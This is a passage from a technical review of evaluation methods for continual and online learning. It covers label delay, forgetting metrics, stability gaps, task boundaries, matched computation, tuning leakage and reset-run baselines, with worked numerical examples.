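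Later work has only partly acted on this criticism. The 2024 survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* lists near-future accuracy among the metrics for online learning. But *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) still chooses its training settings by average online accuracy over the whole stream. This is risky when labels come in bursts, because it may favor the settings that best copy recent labels. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* reports almost double the previous best online accuracy on CLOC. Like several other papers, it scores the unfiltered stream, but CLOC was introduced with some short-term correlations removed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

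### Why using the correlation can be right

A label correlation that will also be present in deployment is useful information, although Hammoud and colleagues call the label correlations spurious. Žliobaitė and colleagues argue formally that the prediction least likely to be wrong is the most probable label given everything the learner knows, including the current input and all the labels that have already arrived. If the last label carries information, a learner that ignores it makes avoidable mistakes.

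They give a formula for adding this information to any classifier that outputs probabilities. It assumes that the label depends on the past only through the previous label:

$$P(y_t = i \mid x_t, y_{t-1}) \;\propto\; P(y_t = i \mid x_t)\,\frac{P(y_t = i \mid y_{t-1})}{P(y_t = i)}$$

Suppose "up" and "down" are equally common, each label repeats the previous one 85% of the time, and the last label was "down". If the inputs alone give "up" a probability of 70%, correcting for the last label lowers it to 29%, so the learner should predict "down". If the inputs alone give "up" 90%, the corrected probability is 61%, so the learner should predict "up" despite the last label.

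The correction greatly improved the accuracy of standard stream classifiers on the Electricity and forest-cover data, though often only to about the level of persistence. In those cases the inputs added almost no predictive information beyond the last label.

In an electricity market, this use of the last label is legitimate. A forecaster who predicts the next half-hour's price direction already knows the last one, so the 85.3% that persistence scores is reward she would actually earn. A learner with 88% accuracy is worth more to her than one with 80%, however it makes its predictions, and test-then-train accuracy ranks them correctly. Comparing each learner with persistence shows whether it was worth building.

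The image streams are different, because a system that guesses where a photograph was taken is useful mainly when nobody has recorded the place. The correct answer therefore probably won't arrive right after each guess. The online accuracies of 50% for the blind classifier and 82% for OverAdapt come from a setup that is unlikely to exist in practice.

### How label delay changes the ranking

The value of recent labels falls as they get older. Suppose two labels are equally common and each repeats the previous one with probability 0.85, independently of anything earlier. If the newest label available is $k$ rounds old, repeating it is right with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7^k$. Compare this with a model that uses only the inputs and is right 75% of the time:

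| Age of the newest label | Accuracy of repeating it | Accuracy of the input-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round (immediate labels) | 85% | 75% |
| 2 rounds | 74.5% | 75% |
| 5 rounds | 58% | 75% |
| 10 rounds | 51% | 75% |

One extra round of label delay removes the persistence predictor's lead. The tracking learner on the thousand-round stream also depends on labels arriving promptly. With immediate labels, it makes one mistake after the rules change, and each round of delay adds another. If labels arrive 50 rounds late, it makes 51 mistakes, and with a delay of 399 rounds or more, it does no better than the frozen learner.

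Near-future accuracy measures the same thing. It is the accuracy on item $t+1+S$ of a predictor trained on labels up to round $t$. A learner whose labels arrive $S$ rounds late also has labels only up to round $t$ when it predicts item $t+1+S$. Near-future accuracy with a shift of 256 is therefore the online accuracy of a learner whose labels arrive 256 items late, except that a deployed learner could also use the 256 unlabelled inputs that arrived in the meantime.

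Hammoud and colleagues choose the shift from the stream, by finding where the blind classifier stops working. An evaluator who knows how late the labels will be in deployment should use that delay instead, even if some correlation remains, because the learner will be able to exploit that correlation in deployment too. The persistence baseline should likewise repeat the newest label that would have arrived under that delay.

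Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the effect of delay directly. Their learner predicted each new batch of images, but its labels arrived 10, 50 or 100 batches later. The learner trained on the newest labelled batch together with random examples from memory. The table gives the loss of online accuracy, in percentage points, compared with immediate labels:

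| Delay | CLOC | CGLM | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 4.4 | 7.9 | 5 |
| 50 batches | 7.4 | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| 100 batches | 8.5 | 9.4 | 34 |

CLOC accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% at the longest delay. The results on CGLM (landmarks) and CLOC (locations) fit the shifts that Hammoud and colleagues found. A CGLM batch has 64 images, so a delay of 10 batches is 640 images. This is beyond the 256 at which recent labels stop helping, and longer delays reduced accuracy only a little more. A CLOC batch has 128 images, so a delay of 100 batches is 12,800 images. This is still within the 16,384 at which the correlation with recent labels disappears, and accuracy kept falling.

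Delayed labels reduce accuracy more when the data drift. Yearbook, the collection of American school portraits that Holzinger and Colletti also used, is only about 300 batches long, so a delay of 100 batches is about a third of the stream. Men's appearance changed quickly in the 1970s, and with immediate labels the learner's accuracy dipped then but soon recovered. With a delay of 10 or 50 batches, the dip was deeper and the recovery later. Csaba and colleagues attribute the losses to both drift and label correlation, but their experiments do not fully separate the two.

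Delay also changed which training method worked best. With immediate labels on CGLM, the best method was training on the newest images. When labels arrived 10 or 100 batches late, Csaba and colleagues did better by replacing the newest labelled batch with random examples from memory, and better still by choosing stored examples that resembled the newest unlabelled images. Choosing similar examples recovered all the accuracy lost to a delay of 10 batches on CGLM, but only a third of it on CLOC. They also tried 12 existing methods for learning from the unlabelled images, but none beat the plain learner when given the same amount of computation.

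### Scoring when labels are late or missing

Late labels delay evaluation as well as learning, because the evaluator can't score a prediction until its label arrives. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies labels as immediate (arriving before the next item), delayed, or infinitely delayed (never arriving).

If every label arrives after the same delay, the score is correct but out of date. If labels arrive 50 rounds late on the thousand-round stream, the latest 100 scored predictions at round 650 are from rounds 501 to 600. The frozen learner got all of them right, but its 50 predictions since then were all wrong. If labels arrive only for a random sample of items, the score is unbiased but noisier.

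Prati and de Faria show that the score becomes biased when the arrival of labels depends on the learner's decisions or on the labels themselves. Suppose a bank's model approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 760 repay, and rejects 200, of whom 100 would have repaid. The bank learns the outcome only for approved loans, so it measures an accuracy of 95% (760 of 800), while the model's accuracy on all applicants is 86% (860 of 1,000). Waiting longer doesn't correct the score, because the bank never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

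Their remedy is to score each unlabelled item using the model's estimated probabilities. If the model gives every rejected applicant a 50% chance of default, and this is correct, the evaluator counts 100 of the 200 rejections as right and gets 86%. When a label arrives, it replaces the estimate. The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. If the model instead gave the rejected applicants an 80% chance of default, the evaluator would count 160 rejections as right and report 92%.

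Prati and de Faria therefore recalibrate the probabilities on the labels that have arrived. This works only if some rejected applicants get labels too. The bank could approve a random 5% of those it would normally reject, which would give it 10 outcomes. That would be enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the bank approves none of them, it can't check the estimate for rejected applicants.

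The correction is also incomplete when the delay depends on the label. If one outcome takes longer to confirm than another, the labels that have arrived over-represent the quicker one. In Prati and de Faria's tests with delayed labels, the method recovered the true recall, the share of a class's items that the model identifies, on some real datasets. It only partly corrected precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right.

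## What do tests on past data add, and should forgetting count against a learner?

Test-then-train scoring tests the learner on each item once, when the item arrives, so it does not measure whether the learner could still answer items from a month ago. Neural networks often cannot, because training on new data changes the weights that older skills depend on. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. By the end, the network classifies every image as an 8 or a 9, so its accuracy on the earlier digits is almost zero.

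Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Much of the work in continual learning, the field that trains one model on a sequence of tasks, aims to prevent it. The field's standard evaluation is the past-data test, in which the evaluator sets aside some items from every task and keeps testing the learner on them after it has moved on to later tasks.

### The accuracy matrix

Suppose a stream consists of $K$ tasks, and let $a_{i,j}$ be the learner's accuracy on the held-out items of task $j$ after it has finished task $i$. These accuracies form a matrix with one row for each stage of training. Here are invented matrices for two learners, P and Q:

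| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P after task 1 | 90% | | |
| P after task 2 | 70% | 88% | |
| P after task 3 | 60% | 74% | 92% |
| Q after task 1 | 80% | | |
| Q after task 2 | 79% | 78% | |
| Q after task 3 | 78% | 77% | 76% |

P learns each task well but later loses much of it. Q learns less and keeps nearly all of it. The three most common scores come straight from the matrix:

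$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{K,j} \qquad \text{learning accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{j,j} \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}(a_{j,j} - a_{K,j})$$

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, which holds the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it. Forgetting is the average drop from the diagonal to the last row, and backward transfer is the same number with the opposite sign.

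Some evaluators test after every training step, not just once per task, and report average anytime accuracy. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. After each step, the evaluators average the accuracy over all tasks so far, and at the end they average these values over all steps. The table below uses only the three tests at the ends of tasks.

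| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Learning accuracy | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Forgetting | 22 points | 1.5 points |
| Average anytime accuracy | 81.4% | 78.5% |

Q scores better on average accuracy and forgetting, and P scores better on the other two. Average accuracy equals learning accuracy minus forgetting times $(K-1)/K$. For P, that is 90 − 22 × 2/3 = 75.3. An evaluator who ranks learners by average accuracy and then penalizes forgetting therefore counts the same loss twice.

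A learner that always guesses at random has no forgetting, so low forgetting alone does not show that a learner is good. A learner can also forget more and still end up more accurate. In *From Generic to Dedicated*, Wu, Wang and Lin (2026) tested their new optimiser, a procedure for updating a network's weights, on 100 classes of small photographs split into ten tasks. They used it with a replay method, which trains on stored past images along with new ones. Replacing the standard optimiser with theirs raised the method's final average accuracy from 28.5% to 36.1%, but also raised its relative forgetting score from 17.2% to 19.3%.

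### The thousand-round stream, tested on its past

On the thousand-round stream, rule A is right up to round 600 and rule B is right afterwards. Suppose an evaluator tests both learners after the last round, on an even mix of all past rounds. The frozen learner still uses A, and the tracking learner now uses B.

| | Frozen learner | Tracking learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes during the stream | 400 | 1 |
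| Accuracy on an even mix of all past rounds | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, with each period as one task | 50% | 50% |
| Learning accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Forgetting | 0 | 100 points |

The frozen learner scores 20 points higher on the past-data test than a learner that made 399 fewer mistakes. The test counts A's answers as correct for the first 600 rounds, though they stopped being correct at round 601.

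Whether a test on past data makes sense depends on the kind of drift. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, research in continual learning mostly uses virtual drift, in which new tasks add inputs without changing the right answers to old ones. An image of a 0 is still a 0 after the network has learned about 8s, so a fall in accuracy on it is a loss of skill. Real drift changes the right answers, and an old answer can become harmful. The guide describes a robot that is rewarded for touching a certain object and later, when the rules change, punished for touching it.

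Even under real drift, old answers may be worth keeping if someone will ask for them. A tax assistant has to apply this year's rules to this year's return and older rules to a late return for an earlier year. A fair test of this has to supply the date. On the past rounds of the example stream, a learner given the round number could score 100%, but no rule without it can score above 60%.

### The case against counting forgetting

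Kumar and colleagues, who propose average reward as the objective for continual learning, object to past-data tests on principle. They argue that knowledge of the past is valuable only if it improves later decisions, so forgetting what the learner will never need again does no harm. Forgetting something it will need may do little harm if it can relearn quickly. They give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language, relearns it for a year-long project and does the job well. A learner may also be able to predict what will recur. For example, it could expect questions about ice cream every summer, but fewer questions about an elected official after the official leaves office.

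They tested these claims on a stream made from MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of all its images in one random way and also shuffled the labels, so that learning one task would hardly help with another. The first task returned after every new task, and all the others appeared once. Every learner made one update per step, on 16 new images and 16 from its memory. The score was online accuracy.

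A learner that could store only 1,000 images quickly forgot the tasks that did not recur, but its online accuracy was similar to that of a learner that could store a million.

Kumar and colleagues wiped one learner's weights and memory after every task. It did worse than a learner that kept everything when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly worse when they lasted 20,000, because relearning took up a small part of each task. For example, if a learner makes 100 mistakes while relearning, that is 5% of the steps in a 2,000-step task but 0.5% in a 20,000-step task.

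Finally, they shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units towards 10. With the long tasks, wiping became the better strategy as the layers got smaller. At 10 units, the learner that kept everything became less accurate over time, because the network was too small to both remember the old tasks and keep learning new ones.

These experiments show that forgetting can be harmless, but not how often it is. The designers made old knowledge useless for every task but one. Each task also had only 400 different images, so the learner saw each of them 80 times in 2,000 steps. Most of its online accuracy therefore came from images it had already trained on, which favours fast memorisation.

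*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on data from all tasks so far with one that starts from scratch at every task, giving both the same amount of computation. Starting from scratch causes extra loss at the beginning of each task. Training on everything causes extra loss throughout the task if old tasks conflict with the current one, because the learner has to compromise between them. In that case, starting from scratch is better once tasks exceed a critical duration. For example, if starting from scratch adds 50 mistakes per task and the compromise adds 2 mistakes in every 100 rounds, retention is better on tasks shorter than 2,500 rounds and worse on longer ones.

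They also argue that a learner designed to do well on all past tasks relies on an implicit forecast that future tasks will come from the same distribution. This is reasonable when the learner is gradually exploring a large but stable world, but wrong when the world changes permanently. An evaluator who chooses a learner by testing it on past data makes the same forecast. In the matrices of P and Q, Q has the higher average accuracy, so it will be right more often if the three tasks are equally common in future. But if the latest task makes up more than about 40% of future items and the other two are equally common, P will be right more often.

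### When a running total is not enough

Kumar and colleagues do not claim that forgetting is always harmless, since average reward falls whenever a learner needs something it has lost. But average reward is defined over an endless run, and an evaluator has only a finite stream. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs about once in 100,000 rounds and the evaluation lasts 10,000 rounds. There is a 90% chance that the condition never occurs in that time. If it doesn't, a learner that can still handle it and one that has forgotten how would get the same cumulative reward, and only a past-data test would distinguish them.

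Relearning also requires mistakes, which may be unacceptable. A driverless car that has forgotten how to brake on ice cannot safely relearn by skidding. Late labels slow relearning.

In other cases, nobody knows what users will ask for. A general assistant may get a question about any subject it has covered, and the questions that arrive during the evaluation are a small sample. Lanzillota and colleagues limit their own argument by accepting that training on all past tasks remains the right standard where memory matters for reasons other than performance on the current stream.

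Retaining old knowledge may also help a learner learn new tasks. Earlier studies had found that methods with less forgetting were not much better at using old knowledge this way. In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen (2023) attributes this finding to how those studies measured the benefit. Methods that protect old knowledge usually restrict how far the network may change, which slows learning on the new task. Chen instead measured how easy it was to learn a new task from the internal representations each method had produced. On several image benchmarks, representations from methods that forgot less made new tasks easier to learn. The result supports keeping old knowledge, but a deployed learner still works under its own restrictions, so its running accuracy may not improve.

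The image-stream experiments of Hammoud and colleagues point the same way, since the networks that retained more also did better on near-future items.

### Lower accuracy is not always lost knowledge

The forgetting score treats every fall in accuracy on an old task alike. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that it mixes up lost knowledge with justified changes of belief and with improvements that new learning brings to old tasks. They instead imagine training the learner on its own predictions. These contain nothing new to the learner, so if this training would change its predictions on average, the learner is losing information. They define its propensity to forget as the size of that change.

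By this definition, the tracking learner does not forget. If it were trained on rule A's answers, it would keep using A, and it drops A only when a real label contradicts it. Its forgetting score in the matrix is still 100 points. Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference has no propensity to forget either. Neural networks do forget, even on stationary data.

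Some of this forgetting is useful. When Sanati and colleagues varied a network's size and its training settings on a regression task, the networks that learned fastest had a moderate propensity to forget, not the lowest. Networks that forgot too little adapted slowly, and learning became unstable in those that forgot too much. The measure does not show how much harm forgetting does, because that depends on what the stream will require later.

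Some drops in accuracy are also temporary. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that developers who treat every drop as lost knowledge may protect far more of a model than necessary.

### The stability gap

Evaluators who test only at the end of each task can miss a sharp drop in accuracy on old tasks when a new one begins, because accuracy then partly recovers. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, found this pattern by testing networks on old tasks after every training step, and named it the stability gap.

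De Lange and colleagues trained a network with a replay memory on 100 classes of images, split into 20 tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9% and its forgetting was 32.3 points, which implies a learning accuracy of about 64%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time since the network had learned it. These minima averaged 0.5%, so at some point after learning a typical task, the network had lost nearly all ability to do it.

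Testing only every 1,000 steps gave an average minimum of 3.6%. Part of this difference is automatic, because adding readings can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. But both figures are far below 32.9%. The gap was wider when successive tasks were less alike.

*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) points out that the stability gap remains even when the network trains on all the old data together with the new, so having too few old images in memory cannot be the whole explanation. The problem is the path that training takes. A path exists from the weights that suit the old tasks to weights that suit all tasks, along which performance on the old tasks stays good, but the optimiser does not follow it. The paper also cites a report of stability gaps in large language models.

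Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in agents that learn to balance a pole. Each of three tasks mixed the agent's four measurements of the pole and the cart or slider beneath it in a different way. The agents kept practising all the tasks so far in equal proportions. Pusch and colleagues tested them every 15 steps early in each task, with 50 runs for each of four algorithms. Under every algorithm, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one change of task and then recovered partly or fully. They also tested weights on the straight line between those before and after each change. For two of the algorithms, average performance on the first task stayed high along this line, so there was a path that avoided the drop, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance dropped sharply on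 the line.

The gap matters if people use the system while it is learning. De Lange and colleagues warn about its effects in safety-critical applications, and about attackers who could cause a sudden drop in performance by feeding the learner a new kind of data. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues add that the risk leads developers to update models less often or retrain them from scratch, which is expensive.

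Averages can hide the gap even with frequent tests. If accuracy on an old task falls from 80% to zero for 50 of 10,000 steps, its average over all steps drops by only 0.4 points. Test-then-train accuracy reflects the drop only if items from the old task keep arriving, in which case it counts each extra mistake.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that a method's stability can differ greatly from its final accuracy. They compared nine methods, including MIR and SCR, on 100 classes of small photographs split into 20 tasks. Their worst-case accuracy combines accuracy on the current task with the lowest accuracy reached on each old task.

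| | Final average accuracy | Average anytime accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | 29.4% | 33.1% | 11.6% |
| SCR | 28.3% | 42.1% | 20.3% |

MIR's lead in final accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs, while SCR leads by about 9 points on each of the other scores. But on a second dataset with 200 classes, SCR is behind on final and worst-case accuracy and about level on anytime accuracy.

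### Where one task ends and the next begins

The accuracy matrix requires a list of tasks, and many streams do not have one. Network traffic, prices and user requests change continuously, so the evaluator has to decide where to cut. On the thousand-round stream, the cut changes the scores although the learners and their answers stay the same:

| Tasks | Average accuracy, frozen | Average accuracy, tracking | Forgetting, tracking |
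|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–600 and 601–1,000 | 50% | 50% | 100 points |
| Two tasks of 500 rounds | 60% | 40% | 100 points |
| Five tasks of 200 rounds | 60% | 40% | 75 points |
| Ten tasks of 100 rounds | 60% | 40% | 67 points |

The tracking learner's forgetting falls as the tasks get shorter because more of them come from the period when rule B applies, and it still makes no mistakes on those at the end. How the evaluator divides the stream into tasks does not change the number of mistakes each learner makes during the stream.

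Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, using 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. They trained a neural network to predict a feature of the traffic at 100 internet addresses ten minutes ahead. They split the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the network and training budget the same.

They compared four training methods. Fine-tuning continues training on each new task, and experience replay adds stored past data. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, while learning without forgetting discourages changes to the model's earlier predictions. In the table, error is the mean squared error times 1,000, and forgetting is the final error on a task minus the lowest earlier error on it, averaged over past tasks. Lower is better for both.

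| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

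Fine-tuning hardly forgets with 30-day tasks but has by far the most forgetting with 44-day tasks, so a developer who tested only 30-day tasks might conclude that the stream needs no protection against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Backward transfer for experience replay is +1.67 with 9-day tasks, meaning that later training improved the earlier forecasts, and −1.95 with 44-day tasks.

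Some of the jump in error at 44 days may have causes other than learning. Changing the task length changes which items are set aside for testing. It also changes the units of the error, because Filat and colleagues rescale the target by its largest training value within each task. Forty weeks contain about 31 tasks of 9 days but only about six of 44, so one period that is hard to predict can strongly affect the 44-day average. All the results come from a single dataset.

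Filat and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between tasks change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so they consider the short tasks the most fragile. Yet the 44-day tasks, which look the most robust by this check, produced the most unusual errors. The check measures sensitivity to the exact position of the boundaries, but not whether the tasks have a suitable length.

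Task length also affects forgetting when the environment does switch between tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), simulated control tasks lasted 50, 200 or 400 generations, with the same total training budget. Forgetting, averaged over methods, grew with task length in every environment, because longer training on one task makes a learner more specialised. Learning accuracy hardly changed, except in one environment where rewards are rare and a learner needs many updates to find them again after a switch. Forgetting scores from benchmarks with long and short tasks are therefore not comparable.

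## What must be equal when two learning methods are compared on a stream?

Task length is one of several choices, made before either learner starts, that can determine which one scores better. An evaluator also has to choose how much computation each learner may use, which data its developers may tune it on, how to account for what it could already do before the stream began, and the order in which it sees the items.

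### Computation

Test-then-train scoring usually pauses the stream while a learner trains, but a real stream keeps going. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network whose users post 350,000 messages a minute. If a filter needs ten minutes to train on one minute's messages, about 3.1 million new ones pile up, and an out-of-date version of the filter has to screen them.

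They therefore tested image classifiers on a stream that does not wait. Their unit of cost was plain experience replay, which trains once per step on 128 new images and 128 random ones from memory. A method that needs $k$ times as much arithmetic finishes an update only every $k$ steps. Until then it predicts with its previous version, and it never trains on the new images it had no time for. These are the results on CLOC, the stream of photographs whose location the learner has to guess, with a memory of 40,000 images:

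| Method | Cost relative to plain replay | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 20.3% |
| Replay with a different loss for new and stored images | 1 | 19.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.33 | 18.7% |
| RWalk, which penalises abrupt changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1% |
| MIR, which selects the stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.9% |
| PoLRS, which trains three copies to set the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
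| GSS, which selects the images to store | 6 | 9.1% |

Accuracy tends to fall as a method's computation increases. Methods that need more computation train on fewer images, which could explain the whole gap, so Ghunaim and colleagues slowed replay down until it skipped as many steps as each method it was compared with. Replay was still more accurate, by up to 3.5 points.

On a slow stream, where every method had time to finish, RWalk beat plain replay, but replay was using only half of RWalk's computation. When replay used the other half for extra updates, it overtook RWalk by a wide margin. With matched computation, it also beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

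These gaps may be this large only on CLOC. Hammoud and colleagues found that learners can raise their online accuracy on CLOC by copying recent labels, and a learner that updates late loses this advantage. The protocol also counts arithmetic operations, which only approximate running time on real hardware.

A method that needs more computation can still be the right choice on a stream that changes rarely. Suppose that after each change a learner errs 60% of the time until its next update is ready. A quick learner updates in 10 rounds and then errs 20% of the time, while a slow one takes 100 rounds and then errs 15% of the time. If changes come every $N$ rounds, the quick learner makes about $0.2N + 4$ mistakes between changes and the slow one about $0.15N + 45$, so the slow learner is better only if changes are more than 820 rounds apart. If the evaluation paused the stream during updates,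 the slow learner would come out ahead however often changes came.

A simpler remedy is to give every method the same amount of computation. Ghunaim and colleagues report that Prabhu and co-authors did this at about the same time and also found that simple replay beat most earlier methods. Csaba and colleagues likewise held computation equal in their label-delay experiments, as did Lanzillota and colleagues when comparing retaining with restarting. Memory use can also be compared. Haug and colleagues recommend measuring it in RAM-hours, where one RAM-hour is one gigabyte of memory used for an hour, but warn that such figures are comparable only on the same hardware and under the same conditions.

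For agents built on large language models, evaluators can measure resource use in money. In *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents watched several weeks of replayed news, market prices and social-media posts, and acted when something happened. Each run had a fixed budget at constant prices and ended if the agent spent it all. One strategy launched three agents at once and followed whichever had done best so far. Because it paid for all three, it dropped the weaker ones early, on days 2 and 7. The simulated clock stopped while a model computed its answer. Jin and colleagues justify this by noting that their agents act only occasionally over several weeks. Stopping the clock would defeat the purpose of a test on a stream of 350,000 messages a minute.

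### Tuning

An untuned baseline can make a new method look like progress. PoLRS originally looked better than replay on CLOC, but Ghunaim and colleagues found that the two scored about the same once they tuned replay properly and removed an extra piece of information, the user album that each photograph came from.

Tuning on the wrong data is harder to spot. Suppose a learner for the thousand-round stream follows rule A before round $r$ and rule B from then on, and the developer chooses $r$. If she tries every value on the whole stream, $r = 601$ gives no mistakes, one fewer than the tracking learner. But choosing that value depends on knowing when the change happens, which nobody could have known at round 600. If she had tuned on only the first 100 rounds, every value of $r$ above 100 would have scored the same.

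Tuning ordinary settings can also use information from the future, though less visibly. For the learner that estimates a rising mean from its latest $n$ observations, the best window was 27 rounds. Suppose the mean rises eight times as fast in the second half of the stream, where the best window is about 7. A developer who tunes on the first half picks 27 and gets an average squared error of about 0.63 over both halves. One who tunes on the whole stream picks 8 or 9 and reports 0.18. Only the first developer could have chosen the window the same way in deployment.

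In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) describe full access to the deployment environment for the agent's whole lifetime as standard practice in deep reinforcement learning, even in work on continual learning. They propose that developers tune on only $k$ percent of the experiment's data, then keep the settings fixed. They tested two widely used algorithms on endless and changing tasks: DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and SAC, which trains one network to choose actions and others to judge them. Both generally performed poorly when tuned this way, but several techniques for preserving a network's plasticity, or ability to learn, did surprisingly well.

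A score from lifetime tuning shows what an agent could do if its developer could see the whole stream in advance. Tuning on an early part of the stream has the weakness of any backtest, because that part may contain no change. If some answers are noisy, early tuning may then favour a learner that hardly adapts. A developer who expects changes can reduce this risk by tuning on older streams of the same kind that contain changes. Ghunaim and colleagues chose settings on the first 5% of CLOC, about 2 million photographs spread over a period of natural drift.

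The two methods must also get the same number of tuning runs. Suppose the settings make no real difference and chance gives repeated runs a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 runs will look about 2.5 points better than a typical run, and the best of 5 about 1.2 points better. This gives a new method tuned with 100 runs a head start of about 1.3 points over a baseline tuned with 5.

In prediction tasks, a developer can avoid choosing a setting by running one copy of the learner per setting and combining the copies with Hedge. With 20 settings and 10,000 rounds, Hedge is guaranteed to make at most 122 more mistakes in expectation than the best setting in hindsight, or 1.2 points of accuracy. This takes twenty times the computation of a single copy, so the comparison must allow a rival method the same amount.

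### What the learner could do already

Cumulative reward includes what a learner would have earned without learning. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks at both the start and end of a stream, while another improves from 30% to 60%. A customer should buy the first, but a researcher comparing ways of learning is interested in the second agent's improvement, which cumulative reward doesn't show separately.

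A reset run repeats the stream with the same learner but, before each item, erases everything it has learned. The difference between the normal run and the reset run is what learning contributed. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea, using puzzles from the ARC collection. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from examples. The main stream has 200 puzzles built from 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so a learner cannot reuse an old answer.

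The benchmark charges for feedback. The learner may ask for up to eight worked examples of the rule at a cost of 1 each, and may submit up to eight answers, each wrong one also costing 1. It hears only whether an answer was right. The charge for puzzle $i$, with $w_i$ wrong answers and $d_i$ examples, is

$$c_i = \begin{cases} w_i + d_i & \text{if the learner solves it} \\ 16 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

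Dividing by 16 gives the share of the budget that the learner used. A learner that solves a puzzle after three examples and one wrong answer has used 25%. A failure always counts as 100%, so a learner gains nothing by giving up early.

Let $U$ be the learner's average use over the stream and $U_0$ that of its reset run. A third number, $U^*$, is what the same system would use with perfect memory, paying the reset run's charge the first time it meets each rule and nothing afterwards. The share learned is

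$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

Suppose the reset run uses 40% of the budget. First meetings are one-eighth of the stream, so if each uses as much of the budget as a later meeting, a learner with perfect memory would use 5%. A learner that uses 25% then has a share learned of (40 − 25)/(40 − 5), or 0.43. A learner that keeps nothing scores about 0, and one that does worse because of its own notes scores below 0.

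The returning puzzles happen to be harder, so comparing later puzzles with earlier ones in the same run is misleading, even though it would take fewer resources. Depending on the model, a system with no memory used 3 to 16 points more of its budget on returning puzzles than on puzzles it was seeing for the first time, which would have looked like a loss of skill in a before-and-after comparison.

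After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the learner and give it 100 new puzzles with rules it has met and 100 with rules it has not. On these tests, they report the fraction of the reset run's spending that the learner saves. They compared several ways of learning with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| Method | Share learned on the stream | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
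| Keep every example bought so far | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Write and store a program for each rule | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Train the model's weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Stored programs and weight training tie on the stream. On new rules, the programs save nothing measurable (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09), because a program for one rule does not solve another, while the interval for weight training is 0.23 to 0.35. The tie would be a fair comparison if the same 25 rules kept returning forever, but the trained model is ahead if new rules keep coming.

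The two methods did not receive equal help. The weight training taught Qwen to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had read expert advice on how to play, and the charging scheme does not count this help. Extra feedback can raise scores. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, reports a median gain of 5.3 percentage points over 17 systems when agents received a diagnosis after a failed submission and could submit once more.

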